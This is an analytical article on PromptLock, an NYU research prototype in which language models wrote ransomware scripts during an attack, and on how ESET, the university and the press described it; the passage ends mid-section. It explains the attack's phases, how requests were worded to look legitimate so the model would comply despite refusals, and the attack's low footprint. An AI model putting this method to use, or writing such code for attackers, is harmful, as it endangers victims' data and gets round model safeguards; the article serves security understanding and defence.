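# PromptLock: the "first AI-powered ransomware" that was a university research prototype

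## What ESET found and how its origin came out

In late August 2025, researchers at the Slovak security company ESET found a set of files that the company named PromptLock and announced as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The files were a research prototype called Ransomware 3.0, which a team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering had written to find out whether an AI model could run an extortion attack from start to finish. The team had uploaded the prototype to a public malware-scanning site while testing it. ESET did not know about the research when it made its announcement. On 3 September it added a note to its article acknowledging the NYU work, but by then the story had spread through the security press.

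Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. It usually contains harmful code that its programmers wrote in advance. The program that ESET (2025) described instead contained prompts, which are written instructions for a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text or code. The program was designed to send these prompts to the model and run the short scripts it returned, which would list the victim's files, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them. Having the model write the malicious code during the attack is called run-time generation, and it makes the code differ each time.

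The model was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released that month. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without going through OpenAI. OpenAI therefore cannot cut off an attacker who runs it this way by suspending an account.

### A file on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a Google-owned site where people upload suspicious files to check them against many antivirus products, and security companies watch it for new malware. Anton Cherepanov, a senior malware researcher at ESET, said in an interview on ESET's site that he reviews new VirusTotal uploads every day, looking for samples that are new or that antivirus engines have missed. He found PromptLock during one of these reviews, rather than while responding to an attack, and analysed it with his colleague Peter Strýček.

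Accounts of the discovery date differ slightly. In CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, Cherepanov dates the discovery to 25 August. The Hacker News (2025), citing ESET, reported that someone in the United States uploaded the files on 25 August. Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) puts the discovery on the morning of 26 August. These accounts may well be compatible. ESET has its headquarters in Bratislava, six hours ahead of New York, so a file uploaded during an American afternoon or evening would have been available to a Slovak researcher the next morning. The upload date of 25 August looks reliable, and the discovery came that day or the day after.

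Cherepanov could extract and read the prompts because they were stored in the program's files as fixed text. When ESET's interviewer asked how he could be certain that OpenAI's model had created the malware, he said only that the code contains references to gpt-oss-20b. People had written the program itself, which would call the model once it was running. ESET published a list of seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows, all written in Go, a programming language that makes it easy to build the same software for different systems. The company said that the model's scripts would also run on macOS, but it listed no Mac version of the program.

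He could not tell from the files who had made them or why, and he told CyberScoop that all he knew of their origin was that they had been uploaded from somewhere in the United States. The program also did not appear in ESET's telemetry, the reports that its products send back from customers' computers. This was decent evidence against a large campaign but weaker evidence against a small or very recent one, because telemetry covers only machines that run ESET's software and the company had known of the files for a day or two at most.

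Security researchers describe malware as "in the wild" when someone has used it against real victims, not when it exists only in a laboratory or a collection of samples. Nobody had evidence that anyone had used PromptLock this way, and ESET did not claim to have any.

### Signs of a test

From its first announcement, ESET described PromptLock as probably a proof of concept or a work in progress. A proof of concept is a program someone builds to show that something can be done, without meaning to use it. In its posts on X, the company cited several indicators of this, two of which appear again in its published material.

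The prompts included a Bitcoin address for the ransom demand. Paganini (2025), relaying ESET's posts in *ESET warns of PromptLock, the first AI-driven ransomware*, reported that it appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. A victim who paid would have sent the money to Nakamoto, not the attacker. A programmer might well use such an address as filler to test the ransom note, but a criminal would have to replace it to get paid.

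The other was a function for destroying data, which ESET's article describes as apparently not yet implemented. In a press release of 27 August, ESET (2025) called it embedded in the code but inactive. The NYU paper *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), however, lists destruction among the prototype's three payloads (the parts of an attack that do the damage) and reports laboratory runs in which it worked. The accounts may differ because the team finished that part after building the files it uploaded, or because ESET's analysts were looking inside the program for code that the model writes only during an attack.

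According to The Hacker News, the instructions for writing the ransom note distinguished between three kinds of infected machine: a personal computer, a company server and a power distribution controller. These closely match the targets in the NYU experiment, which were a personal computer, a company server and an embedded controller. Raz and colleagues had not yet published that experiment, so ESET could not make the comparison.

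None of this pointed specifically to a university, since a criminal developer halfway through a project would also leave placeholders and unfinished functions. The signs were good evidence that the program was incomplete, but rather poor evidence that its makers meant no harm. ESET's phrase, "proof of concept or work in progress", left their intent open.

### From the announcement to the correction

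ESET first announced the files in a post on X dated 26 August, which Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reproduces in an article of the same date. A press release naming Cherepanov and Strýček followed on 27 August. ESET therefore took about a day, possibly less, to announce the files after finding them, which left little time to look for an author. It explained on X that, despite the indications that this was not operational malware, it thought it had a responsibility to tell the security community about such developments.

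NYU announced its own research the same week, in an entry for 28 August in its running news list, *Cybersecurity News and Insights*. The headline is about LLMs carrying out complete ransomware attacks autonomously and mentions neither ESET nor PromptLock. The research paper appeared at about the same time; The Hacker News reported in a 3 September update that it had been published the previous week. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, lead author Md Raz indicates that ESET's discovery and the coverage of it led the team to make its announcement earlier. If he means the 28 August announcement, NYU already knew by then that PromptLock was its own program.

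On 3 September ESET added a note to the top of its article saying that the NYU researchers had been in touch and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples on VirusTotal. The company took this as support for its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and it stood by its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The NYU researchers were more direct, confirming to CyberScoop that they had created the code. The Hacker News updated its story the same day as ESET, and Infosecurity Magazine did so on 5 September. The researchers also contacted the Australian site iTnews to explain that the code was theirs, according to its article *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

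It is unclear how soon ESET learned that the files were a research prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a short undated item on the school's website, reports that ESET announced its discovery "only to learn two days later" what the files were. ESET's note came eight days after its first post but does not give the date on which NYU made contact, so the two accounts could both be correct if ESET heard on 28 August and took six days to amend its article. The one outside account of the timing, Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), suggests that ESET heard later. It puts the contact in the week of the correction and the paper in the week before. This is weak evidence, because the reporter may have inferred the timing from the date of ESET's note.

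The "two days" most likely comes from the gap between ESET's post on 26 August and NYU's announcement of its own research on 28 August. If so, the truth became available after two days, and someone at NYU later described that as when ESET found out. ESET publicly acknowledged the connection on 3 September, but when it privately learned of it remains unknown.

### The NYU team and its upload

Six people wrote the paper: Md Raz, Meet Udeshi, P.V. Sai Charan, Prashanth Krishnamurthy, Farshad Khorrami and Ramesh Karri, all in the department of electrical and computer engineering at NYU Tandon in Brooklyn. Raz is a doctoral candidate. Karri leads the project, and his NYU Tandon profile lists him as chair of the department and a co-founder, in 2009, of the NYU Center for Cyber Security. They were an established security group working in the open, and they acknowledge partial public funding from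 the US Department of Energy's National Energy Technology Laboratory, the National Science Foundation, and New York State's science and technology agency.

Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student newspaper, reports that work on the project began in late July and that the team finished its evaluation by the end of August. Raz told CyberScoop that the team had used open-source software, rented commodity hardware and "a couple of GPUs", the processors that usually run AI models. He said that ransomware was getting worse while AI was getting much better, and that the team wanted to know whether a threat nobody had yet seen in use was feasible. Udeshi told the student paper that the team wanted to alert the security community to a new class of threat, and that the prototype was never meant to be usable by criminals.

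Raz said the team uploaded the program to VirusTotal during its final testing, which fits the date, since 25 August falls in the last week of the evaluation. He did not say what the test was for, but the team probably wanted to see whether antivirus products would detect the file, which is the ordinary use of the site. He said none of the major products flagged it. According to iTnews, the team had not clearly marked the files as academic work. The program contained ransomware instructions and had passed as clean, which is the kind of file that researchers like Cherepanov look for on VirusTotal. Raz later called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it brought attention to the problem.

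The upload is in some tension with the team's own paper, in which Raz and colleagues state that they released no usable ransomware samples and never deployed what they had made outside controlled test environments. At least seven working or near-working files had reached a site where outside researchers could examine them, and ESET had been able to read the prompts and give screenshots of them to reporters. But uploading a file to a scanner is not the same as running it on someone's computer, and NYU's announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, described the prototype as non-functional outside the laboratory. Raz also told CyberScoop that the team was withholding many of its other materials, including scripts and the records of requests to the model, for fear that attackers would use them. Whether the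 paper's statement is accurate therefore depends on what "usable" means. The files were not ready for use in a real attack, but the team had made them available to outsiders, and anyone who obtained a copy and knew how to examine it could read the prompts.

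## What the prototype did in the laboratory

The prompts that outsiders could read in the uploaded files do nothing unless a language model answers them. The NYU experiment mostly tested how well two models did so.

### How the program worked

The model that wrote the prototype's scripts ran on another machine. The program ran each script on the victim's machine, then sent the model a record of what had happened. If the record showed a failure, the model described the fault and the program requested a new version. This let the attack get past coding mistakes without human help.

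The attack had four phases. In the first, the scripts collected basic facts about the machine, such as its operating system and the user's name, and listed the files in the user's home folders. The model then picked out the files that looked most useful for extortion and wrote a script to read them. In the third phase, it chose whether to copy the files to the attacker's server, encrypt them or destroy them, and wrote the code to do so. Finally, it wrote a ransom note to the victim using information gathered in the earlier phases. The researchers worded each request to the model so that it looked like a legitimate task.

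If the model failed to write a working script for copying files out, the prototype fell back on upload code that the researchers had written in advance. The team's description of the prototype as needing only natural-language prompts is therefore slightly too strong.

### Where the model ran

ESET wrote that the program used OpenAI's model "locally", which caused some confusion. SecurityWeek's article *PromptLock* took this to mean that the model had to run on the victim's own computer, which would need more computing power than most computers have. But the article also reports that ESET had seen the program send requests to the local network. ESET thought these might be going to a model server there, or to a relay that passed them to a server elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine described the relay as the attacker's method, since it avoids downloading a several-gigabyte file to the victim's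 machine.

The researchers ran the model on a separate server with two data-centre graphics processors and connected it to the test machines over a local network, with a relay in between. In a real attack, both the relay and the model could run on a remote server that the attacker controls. The victim's computer therefore needs no special hardware, but its network has to let the program reach the model throughout the attack.

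*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) argues that the NYU models still require server-class hardware, so an attacker could not realistically pack one inside the malware. This is clearly true of gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model can run on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, an analysis of the samples by the security company Splunk. But it still takes up about 13 GB of disk space, and Splunk's analysts took the choice of such a large model as a hint that the program was research.

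### The experiment

The researchers prepared three kinds of target: a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) that represented an industrial controller. For each kind they made ten sets of 200 to 500 files each. Every set contained ten sensitive files, drawn at random from a larger pool and mixed with harmless ones. They then ran the attack with gpt-oss-20b and with gpt-oss-120b.

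The paper reports 30 runs in total, but this must mean 30 for each model. A total of 30 would allow only five runs for each model on each target, and five runs could not have produced success rates such as 10%, 70% and 90%.

Both models' scripts listed 98% of the files, but the models had more trouble recognising which ones mattered. The table shows the share of the ten planted files that each model picked out, and the share of the files it chose on which the payload worked.

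| Target | Sensitive files found, 20b | Sensitive files found, 120b | Payload worked, 20b | Payload worked, 120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% | 86% | 91% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% | 93% | 100% |
| Average | 63% | 69% | 90% | 96% |

Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that the whole attack would have hit about 57% of the sensitive files with the smaller model and about 66% with the larger. This assumes the payloads worked as well on the planted files as on anything else the models chose.

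The researchers suggest that the models did worse on the controller because its sensitive files were less familiar. A list of passwords is obviously private, whereas a configuration file may be vital to a machine without being private. File names probably explain much of the difference, because the model chose its targets from a list of names before reading any of the files. The paper's examples for the personal computer include "Family_SSN_List.csv" and a file of exported iCloud passwords, and one of the harmless files is a numbered picture of a cat. Some people name their files this clearly, but many do not, so the 78% and 83% figures probably would not hold on an ordinary computer.

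The measure also leaves out false alarms. It is the share of the ten planted files that a model found, so a model that chose every file on the disk would score 100%.

Both models were very consistent in choosing a payload. They copied files from the personal computer, encrypted them on the server and destroyed them on the controller, except in one server run where gpt-oss-20b chose copying as well as encryption. The researchers count these choices as correct because they suit the type of machine. This is debatable for the controller, since a victim has little reason to pay for files that the attacker has destroyed without keeping a copy. Those runs look more like sabotage than extortion, although each still ended with a ransom note.

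### Refusals and faulty encryption

The larger model was better at most of the work but often refused to write code that would read out private files. This step succeeded in two of its ten runs on the personal computer, one of ten on the server and four of ten on the controller. With the smaller model, it succeeded in 28 of 30 runs.

In one server run that the team monitored closely, gpt-oss-120b refused to read out the files it had selected, but the attack continued and the model wrote the code that encrypted them. Encryption required only the list of file names, which the program already had. The refusal did affect the ransom note. The researchers say it was not personalised, because personalising it depended on the contents of the files.

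That admission is hard to reconcile with their general finding that both models wrote accurate, personalised notes in every run. The larger model failed to read out the files in 23 of its 30 runs. Its notes in those runs could still have mentioned the victim's name and file names, but probably not the files' contents. The researchers judged the notes by reading them and had no way to test whether a victim would have paid.

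The smaller model refused less often but made more coding mistakes. Its encryption script ran successfully in eight of ten attempts on the server, but only one of the eight implemented the intended cipher correctly. An attacker could have adapted the decryption tool to allow for most of the errors, but in rare cases a mistake could leave the encryption weak or the files impossible to recover. An attacker who cannot restore the files has nothing to offer in return for payment. The larger model's encryption code was always correct, and the team concluded that the task needs a model of that size. The samples that ESET found were set up to use the smaller model.

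### Figures that do not agree

Several of the paper's numbers conflict. One table gives success rates for each step of the attack, including target selection. According to the text, a run succeeds at this step only if the model finds all ten sensitive files. The larger model scores 100% for target selection on the controller, but a separate table shows that it identified 48% of the files on the same machine. The same problem appears in four of the six combinations of model and target, where the share of supposedly perfect runs is higher than the share of files found. Most likely, "success" in the first table meant only that the model returned a usable list. The identification rates are the better guide to what the models could do.

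A smaller discrepancy concerns copying files out. The text gives a success rate of 65%, but the table gives 70% for the larger model and 50% for the smaller one on the personal computer, an average of 60%. The two models succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts on the personal computer, and the smaller model also succeeded in one extra run on the server. Thirteen successes divided by 20 is 65%, so the researchers may have counted the extra success but not the extra attempt.

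The best identification rate for sensitive files was 83%, for gpt-oss-120b on the personal computer. iTnews misleadingly reported that the models correctly flagged "63 to 96 percent of sensitive files", depending on the type of system, and Washington Square News gave the same range.

The 63% to 96% range appears to merge two different measures. The 63% is the smaller model's average for finding sensitive files, and the 96% is the larger model's average for carrying out a payload on files it had already chosen. They are the lowest and highest of four neighbouring numbers in the bottom row of the paper's table. The correct range for identification is 63% to 69% across the models' averages, or 38% to 83% across individual targets. Since two outlets printed the same mistake, it probably came from NYU's publicity.

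### What an attack would cost

The researchers estimate that a complete run used 23,000 tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models. They put the cost at about $0.70 at GPT-5's rates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists a price of $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. The limits are easy to work out:

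- if all 23,000 tokens were input, the run would cost about $0.03;
- if all of them were output, it would cost $0.23.

The paper's figure is therefore at least three times too high for the reported number of tokens. At the output price, $0.70 would pay for 70,000 tokens. The team may have included costs beyond the tokens it counted, but it does not explain the calculation. The error barely weakens the paper's argument, since correcting it makes the attack even cheaper.

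There are better reasons to be careful with the estimate. The experiment didn't use GPT-5, so nobody had shown that it would carry out the tasks. The researchers say smaller open-weight models could reduce the cost to zero, but an attacker would still have to buy or rent a machine to run them. The token count also comes from machines with a few hundred files. The steps that process the full file list were among those that used the most tokens, so attacking a computer with many thousands of files would cost more unless the attacker shortened the list.

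### What the tests left out

The experiment began with the prototype already running on the victim's machine. The prototype could not break in, spread to other computers or gain greater control over the one it was on. It also could not re-establish itself after a restart (known as persistence), had no advanced methods of evading security software, and did not negotiate with victims. The researchers acknowledge these omissions and argue that others could add the missing parts. Still, breaking in and spreading are a large part of a real ransomware operation. The experiment did not test whether these models could do either, and the cost estimate excludes both.

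NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* repeats the university's description of the prototype as non-functional outside the laboratory, and Splunk's test helps to explain what this means. The sample contained fixed addresses for the servers it relied on, and without a model running on them it would receive no scripts to run, so Splunk's analysts had to connect it to their own model server. The model responded so slowly on their equipment that some requests timed out, and they submitted the prompts by hand instead. One of the resulting scripts encrypted files after what they call "minor tweaks".

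The uploaded files could not have carried out an attack as they stood, because they depended on a server that only the laboratory provided. The method itself may still work outside a laboratory. ESET's Anton Cherepanov reached a similar judgement from the samples alone, saying that the program showed some sophistication but that "the current implementation does not pose a serious threat".

### How quiet the attack was

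The researchers also claim that this kind of ransomware leaves few traces on the machine it attacks. Conventional ransomware is often detectable from the burst of disk and processor activity it causes as it encrypts large numbers of files. The team looked for such signs by recording processor, disk, network and operating-system activity during one attack by gpt-oss-120b on the company server. The model found nine of the ten sensitive files, and the program encrypted all nine. Disk and processor activity stayed low apart from a few spikes, and network traffic remained below 30 KB per second.

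These results come from one run, and encrypting nine files would cause fairly little activity no matter who or what wrote the code. The team attributes the small footprint to the choice of only a few valuable files. An attacker who wanted to encrypt a company's whole file store would have to read and write far more data. The record of operating-system activity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers plotted only the 15 most frequent types of request. File writes may be missing from the plot just because there were too few of them.

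The group later ran a similar program three more times, this time with gpt-oss-20b. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that hides identifying marks in decoy documents, so that a filter can recognise them before they reach the model. The filter stopped two of the attacks before they encrypted anything. The undefended attack finished in about 177 seconds, after 17 calls to the model and three attempts at encryption. It produced 269 KB of network traffic, or roughly 1.5 KB per second. This supports the finding about network activity, but it comes from the same group and again involved only ten target files.

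### How far models have moved since

The 2025 results are for two open-weight models that were new that August, and leading models have since become much better at this kind of coding. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write and test a program that finds, encrypts and sends out files. Each working version cost between $0.41 and $0.73. The code varied between versions, as it had in the NYU runs, but a single static signature (a fixed pattern that antivirus software uses to recognise a file) matched every version.

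*ORCAGen* (2026), a study of ways to deceive malware, compared how well several models wrote test malware and the code to counter it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed an average of 0.07 corrections per task, while Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, needed 1.73. The tasks differ from NYU's, so the results are not directly comparable, but coding mistakes like those that held back gpt-oss-20b have become rare in the best commercial models.

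Small models that an attacker can run privately remain less reliable. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), one such model ran on ordinary hardware and directed an attack through a similar cycle of issuing commands and reading the results. It completed 10.9% of the tasks it attempted and consistently failed to recover from errors. Neither this experiment nor the *ORCAGen* comparison covers the largest open-weight models, which are considerably more capable and which an attacker could run on a rented server.

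## Whether ESET, the university and the press described it fairly

ESET has a good defence against the claim, made in many later accounts, that it mistook a laboratory program for a criminal one. ESET (2025) put its proof-of-concept caveat in the second paragraph of the article announcing PromptLock. It also published identifying codes for the samples, which let other security companies find the same files and check its analysis.

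ESET also had a reason to go public before it knew who had written the files. No major antivirus product had flagged them, so if the author had been a criminal, waiting would have left other antivirus companies' customers exposed. ESET could have warned those companies privately, but public warnings about new techniques are normal in the security industry, and this one clearly stated its main limitation.

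In its September note, ESET said that its findings "remain valid". The technical findings do, since Raz and colleagues describe the same design that ESET had worked out from the files. ESET's claims about the importance of its discovery are harder to defend.

### A "very real" threat and not a serious one

In its press release of 27 August, ESET called PromptLock "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate". It said twice that it considered the program a proof of concept but that the threat it represented was "very real". Cherepanov added that AI had made sophisticated attacks dramatically easier to launch and had removed the need for teams of skilled developers.

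Yet in the interview on ESET's own site, he said the current version did not pose a serious threat. He added that good security software can recognise the main program, because only the scripts change between runs.

These statements can be reconciled. Cherepanov was judging the files themselves, while the press release was mostly about what others might build later, and a weak first example can still be an early sign of something important. But ESET's evidence supported the modest judgement much better than the dramatic one. ESET had seven files, no victims and no known author, which isn't enough to show that criminals were changing how they worked.

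The remark about skilled developers looks particularly weak in hindsight, because a team of skilled developers built PromptLock. NYU Tandon lists its members as two doctoral candidates, a postdoctoral researcher, a senior research scientist and two senior authors. Cherepanov may still be right about future attackers, since copying a design takes less skill than inventing it.

### How ESET described it later

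ESET had known the program's origin for more than three months when it published its threat report for the second half of 2025. In the chapter on AI malware, ESET (2025) said that NYU academics had pointed to their prototype, which "matched the analyzed sample", a firmer description than the "closely resembles" in its September note. The chapter classes PromptLock as experimental and distinguishes it from two programs that attackers had used against real victims: LameHug, which collects documents for spies, and QuietVault, which steals software developers' login credentials. In the same chapter, another ESET expert, Juraj Jánošík, predicted that direct use of AI to generate malware would "remain limited and specific" and that the bigger changes would come in scams and other forms of deception.

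Anyone who read only the summaries got a different impression. In the report's foreword, ESET wrote that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" with its discovery of PromptLock. ESET repeated the passage in a press release on 16 December (ESET, 2025) and on the web page introducing the report (ESET, 2025). Neither mentions NYU or calls PromptLock a proof of concept.

ESET's December report is the least defensible part of its record. ESET did not know in August who had written PromptLock, but by December it did. It also had better evidence for the same claim, because LameHug and QuietVault had reached real victims. The report still features PromptLock most prominently, which ESET had discovered itself. It even repeats Cherepanov's comment about skilled developers almost word for word, as if ESET had learned nothing since August about who wrote PromptLock.

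ESET's publicity in 2026 still did not mention PromptLock's university origin. On 19 February, ESET (2026) announced PromptSpy, an Android program that uses Google's Gemini model to navigate a phone's screen, and called it the second AI-powered malware the company had discovered, after PromptLock. In its summary for the first half of the year, ESET (2026) referred to "the emergence of the first AI-powered ransomware in 2025".

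ESET's chief security evangelist, Tony Anscombe, made a stronger claim. *The ransomware evolution* (Tredger, 2026) quotes him as saying of PromptLock that "the AI is actually used during the attack" and that this was "the first time we've seen that". But PromptLock had not been used in an attack outside the laboratory. If "we" meant the security industry, he was also wrong that it was the first, because LameHug's operators had used a model during real attacks before ESET found PromptLock.

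### How the story grew

CyberScoop's first report, by Derek B. Johnson, began with ESET claiming to have identified the first AI-powered ransomware "in the wild". Further down, Johnson included ESET's caveats, among them that the signs suggested it was not "fully operational malware deployed in the wild". Readers who knew the usual meaning of "in the wild" would have thought there were victims, at least until they reached the later paragraphs, though Johnson may have meant only that the files were circulating on a public site.

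Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* never called the program a proof of concept. The line below its headline credited "hackers" with finally finding a practical use for local AI models. The article also joked that AI had won over "at least some ransomware operators", although the only people known to have used the program were academics.

PC Gamer's *Oh goody, the 'first known AI-powered ransomware' has been discovered* drew on the Tom's Hardware article and added a technical mistake. Tom's Hardware had repeated ESET's word "locally" without explaining where the model ran, and PC Gamer, like SecurityWeek, took it to mean on the victim's computer. PC Gamer told readers that the program was harder to detect because it needed no constant internet connection, and that they could defeat it by not running AI models at home.

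This was bad advice, because the attack works even if the victim has no AI software. Defenders may also be able to detect the program by its traffic to a remote model. According to iTnews, the NYU team recommended controlling outgoing connections to AI services and monitoring access to sensitive files. ESET's ambiguous wording partly caused the confusion, although Cherepanov had explained the remote set-up to CyberScoop.

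TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* was more careful in its text than in its presentation. In the rest of the headline, TechRadar promised to explain "why we should all be worried". The section headed "Use in the wild" reported that nobody had seen PromptLock attack anyone. The article also quoted ESET's full caveat, but then said that real attacks were clearly only a matter of time.

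The Stack published a calmer article that same week, *AI ransomware discovery not a cause for concern... yet*. It quoted Cherepanov's milder judgement and included his points about remote models and detection, but it also reported his warning about a significant shift in cybercrime. The more alarming articles drew on the same discovery and the same researcher, so most of the difference came from what each outlet chose to emphasise.

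### Corrections that added new mistakes

The Hacker News (2025) and Infosecurity Magazine added the NYU connection to their original articles, which is the most useful kind of correction because it reaches people who find the old story through a search. CyberScoop, SecurityWeek and Tom's Hardware published new articles instead. Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer and TechRadar do not appear to have added notes to their original articles.

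The new articles got the origin right, but several misrepresented what ESET had believed. In its follow-up, CyberScoop repeated that ESET had claimed to find the ransomware in the wild. iTnews wrote that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware developed by malicious actors, and Slashdot wrote that Cherepanov had mistakenly thought the program was in the wild. Digital Watch wrote in *Ransomware 3.0 raises alarm over AI-generated cyber threats* that ESET had identified the files as live malware. It also described the prototype as simulating an attack starting with the intrusion, although the NYU experiment began on machines that were already infected.

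SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* handled this better, reporting that the NYU researchers had confirmed ESET's assessment. But its headline applied the term "AI-powered ransomware" to a different case, in which criminals had used Anthropic's coding assistant to break into organisations and extort them. People directed that operation, whereas the NYU program was built to run without them.

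On 6 September, three days after ESET's note, the South African news channel eNCA still ran the uncorrected story, under the headline "First ever AI powered ransomware uncovered". The item is one of five articles grouped under *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, an entry in a database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The database uses AI to classify each article as describing an incident, in which harm has occurred, or a hazard, in which harm plausibly could occur.

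The system correctly labelled the NYU affair a hazard overall, but it labelled the eNCA item an incident on the grounds that the ransomware "directly leads to harm by encrypting or locking users' data". This treats what the program was designed to do as something that had happened to real users. The overall label makes the error less misleading, but anyone who looked up only the eNCA item would find a record of harm that never took place.

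ESET's December report prompted more press coverage. TechRadar's *AI-created ransomware and NFC attacks lead the surge in new cyberattacks* presented PromptLock as leading a surge, although no known attacks had used it. (NFC is the short-range wireless technology behind contactless payments, and ESET had measured an 87% rise in detections of malware that abuses it.) The article described PromptLock as a proof of concept that readers were unlikely to encounter, but it didn't mention NYU.

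Digital Watch's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat* was worse, because it cited the ESET report as showing that AI-powered malware was "now targeting systems globally" and gave PromptLock as its example of an active threat. The report's chapter on AI malware mentioned the NYU origin, and Digital Watch's other article had described the same program as a laboratory prototype. The mistake is easier to understand because ESET's summaries presented PromptLock as the moment when theory became reality.

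### What the university said and did

The claim that ESET had been fooled came partly from NYU. In a statement quoted by iTnews, Raz said the first alarm was based on "an erroneous belief that our prototype was in-the-wild ...". He argued that the mistake showed such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". According to Washington Square News, the university made a similar argument in its press release, citing ESET's belief that a criminal had written the prototype as a sign that it was viable.

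But ESET's analysts had recognised that the program was probably unfinished and not in use. They didn't know who wrote it because the author's name wasn't in the files, and readers can infer very little from that about how sophisticated the program was.

Raz had some excuse, because ESET's press release presented PromptLock as a new type of ransomware and a development in cybercrime, and some of the coverage did describe it as being in the wild. Someone following the news that week could easily have thought ESET had said so too.

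The university kept making the claim after ESET's position was clear. One NYU Tandon page says security analysts "mistook it for real malware", and another says ESET learned that it was "not actual malware". These statements are debatable, since a program that can encrypt someone's files is arguably malware whoever writes it. But NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* says ESET initially mistook the prototype for "an active threat", which is wrong.

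The team could also have prevented much of the confusion. ESET points out in its threat report that paying VirusTotal customers can search files that others upload, so the researchers should have expected security companies to find theirs. They could have put the project's name and a contact address in the program, left a comment beside the file on VirusTotal, or warned antivirus companies in advance. A comment would not have affected the scan results.

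The team states in the paper that it released no usable samples, but does not mention the upload, which had taken place only days earlier. Readers needed to know about the upload to judge that statement. The team was also only partly cautious with its other materials, because the paper includes prompts and an example of generated code.

Daily Security Review's *PromptLock Ransomware Uses AI to Encrypt and Steal Data* reported that a researcher had described the program as an unintentional leak. This fits poorly with Raz's account of a deliberate upload. The team probably meant to test the file but not to publicise it.

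Raz openly acknowledged that the misunderstanding had helped, calling the upload a stroke of luck and telling CyberScoop that presenting the program as in the wild "really made coverage widespread". He also said the team had not designed the file to stand out, and there is no evidence that it planned the publicity. Once the story was public, the researchers corrected the account of the prototype's origin, but they also used the mistaken version of events as evidence that it was dangerous.

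### Whether it was the first

ESET called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware. In its announcement, as quoted by Slashdot, NYU accepted the description and called the prototype "the first to be AI-powered". These claims can be checked against three other programs that used a language model to write code or commands while they were running.

| Program | Date | Was it ransomware? | Was it used against victims? |
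|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba | Published in 2023 | No, it recorded keystrokes | No, it was a demonstration |
| MalTerminal | Probably written before November 2023; described in September 2025 | Yes, as one of two options | No known use |
| LameHug | Reported in July 2025 | No, it stole documents | Yes, for espionage |
| PromptLock | Found in August 2025 | Yes | No |

Raz and colleagues cite BlackMamba, from the security company HYAS, as an earlier prototype that generated its keystroke recorder during the attack. They note that HYAS did not measure how well it performed. PromptLock was therefore not the first malware to use run-time generation. BlackMamba also undermines ESET's statement in its December report that PromptLock stood out from earlier finds because it used an OpenAI model to write malicious scripts and then ran them. BlackMamba had also used an OpenAI model to write malicious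 code and run it, two years earlier.

LameHug is the strongest counterexample to broader claims about AI-powered malware, because it had real targets. Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025. According to ESET's report, LameHug used a model to generate short Windows commands for gathering sensitive documents, and CERT-UA linked the attacks with medium confidence to Sednit, a Russia-aligned group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. Its operators wanted information and did not demand payment, so it doesn't contradict the claim about ransomware.

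SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described MalTerminal in September 2025, a few weeks after ESET's announcement. The program let its operator choose between ransomware and a tool for controlling a computer remotely, then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the code. It relied on an OpenAI service address that went out of use in early November 2023, so SentinelLABS concluded that it probably dated from before then. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and thought it might be a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security testing.

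If MalTerminal counts as ransomware, PromptLock was not the first AI-powered ransomware to exist. ESET's original wording was still accurate because it included the word "known", and SentinelLABS had not yet described MalTerminal in August 2025. ESET could also accurately say that it was the first to report such a program. But in its 2026 summary, ESET dropped "known" and referred to the first AI-powered ransomware, which is probably false.

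"AI-powered" is also a loose term. In their review of earlier work, Raz and colleagues cite a study that used several language models to produce working ransomware samples. If the label covers ransomware that a model wrote before an attack, that study also came before PromptLock.

Ransomware 3.0 makes a narrower claim that is better supported. The NYU researchers write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to demonstrate a "fully closed-loop" ransomware attack directed by a language model, with payloads chosen for the target and personalised demands. MalTerminal left the choice of attack to a human operator, BlackMamba only recorded keystrokes, and LameHug made no demands. "Fully" is too strong, because the experiment left out breaking in and spreading. But it was the first published demonstration of a language model carrying out a ransomware attack, from an already infected machine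 to a ransom note, without human decisions along the way.

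## Whether it was an early warning or hype

A laboratory demonstration matters to network defenders only if criminals are likely to do something similar. In 2025 nobody could be sure whether they would. By late 2026 investigators had described several extortion attacks in which an AI model did much of the work, so the predictions can be compared with events.

### The warning

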